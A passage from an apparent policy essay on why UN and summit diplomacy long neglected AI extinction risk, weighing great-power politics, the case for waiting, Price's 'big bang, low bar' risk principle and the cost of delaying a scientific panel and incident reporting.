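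The remaining explanation, the need for great-power consent, limits what states can agree on but does not fully explain why officials rarely thought about extinction. Before 2023 consent was seldom tested. UNESCO's experts removed their own two phrases before governments began to negotiate, and nobody tabled an extinction clause in Geneva for Russia to block. Experts may have dropped such ideas because they expected a refusal, but no document proves it.

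The American government's wishes are the best available explanation for what is in the agreed texts since 2023. Gerundino and colleagues list what happened after the Bletchley summit. China did not sign either of the main government texts at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 and the Delhi summit in February 2026 dropped direct references to "AI safety". In June 2025 the American government reorganised its AI Safety Institute into a centre whose task no longer includes safety. The wording of the texts changed as the American government's wishes changed, even though the evidence of danger was growing and much the same people were warning of it.

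This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, but it is a rough one. The United States was not the only government to lose interest in the word "safety", and summit hosts have their own reasons for choosing a theme.

The events of 2022 and 2023 do not allow a comparison that isolates one cause, because ChatGPT, the expert statements, the companies' sudden commercial importance and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing all arrived or intensified within about eight months and influenced one another. ChatGPT and GPT-4 helped to change the minds of Hinton and Bengio, which gave Guterres prominent experts to cite. Investment in AI drew governments' attention but also made them reluctant to restrain the technology. To separate the effect of the technology from that of the experts, we would need a year in which AI advanced sharply and no famous scientist spoke up. The closest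 is 2020, when GPT-3 appeared and diplomats took no notice, but they were occupied with the pandemic.

At most, the evidence supports the view that visible AI progress, vouched for by the people responsible for it, probably brought extinction risk into multilateral discussions, while great powers' objections have kept it out of the negotiated texts.

### Was it right to wait?

One defense of the UN's neglect rests on what a sensible official knew in 2016. Expert surveys put human-level AI decades away, with wide disagreement, and the leading systems played board games. Rules written for those systems might well have missed the technology that came next. The European Union had this problem with its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. Legislators had to add requirements for general-purpose models in 2023 because the draft had been designed around specific uses. A treaty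 from 2017 would have been more outdated and harder to amend.

Early alarm could also have backfired. If the UN had declared an emergency in 2016 and achieved nothing by 2021, it would have had less authority in 2023. The warnings might also have encouraged the race that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh feared. Delegates from poorer countries had urgent uses for their time. When the danger did become visible, the UN acted, and the Council met eight months after ChatGPT's release and two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

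A principle that Price calls "big bang, low bar" supports critics of the delay. It holds that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. NASA managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while their own engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests that a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk would be something like that of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights.

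The 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome in Grace's survey, which UNICRI and INTERPOL had in front of them in 2019, is half a million times Price's limit. Even if the researchers had overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still have been 500 times too high. The comparison shows only how large the gap is, because Price's limit is a risk per flight and the survey figure is a one-off guess about history. Price accepts the usual objection, that tiny probabilities of enormous disasters can be used to forbid anything, as a fair worry in general, but 5 per cent is not tiny.

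The other part of the case is the time lost. In September 2024 governments agreed to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report 21 months later. If they had accepted the similar proposal of February 2019 and worked at the same pace, the first report would have come out in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The panel's *Preliminary Report* says that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time it is clear "it may be too late to act on it". In early 2020 a UN health official told Nathan and Hyams much the same about pandemics: "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

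Political conditions might also have been better for an earlier start. In 2019 the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the G20's AI principles, and they seem unlikely to do the same for a safety text now. But they agreed easily in 2019 partly because the principles required nothing of them, and a stronger text might have failed then too.

Waiting to write binding rules was defensible, and in hindsight probably wise, since nobody knew what the rules should apply to, but there was no good reason to put off the cheap preparatory work. The White House committee that set superintelligence aside in 2016 still recommended funding research on long-term AI. UNESCO's experts had a sentence asking governments to do the same, and the funding would have taken a negligible share of any research budget.

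Incident reporting is a similar case. Airlines and hospitals have reported accidents to common standards for decades, and an official in 2018 could have wanted the same for AI without believing in superintelligence. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Bengio was still asking the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident.
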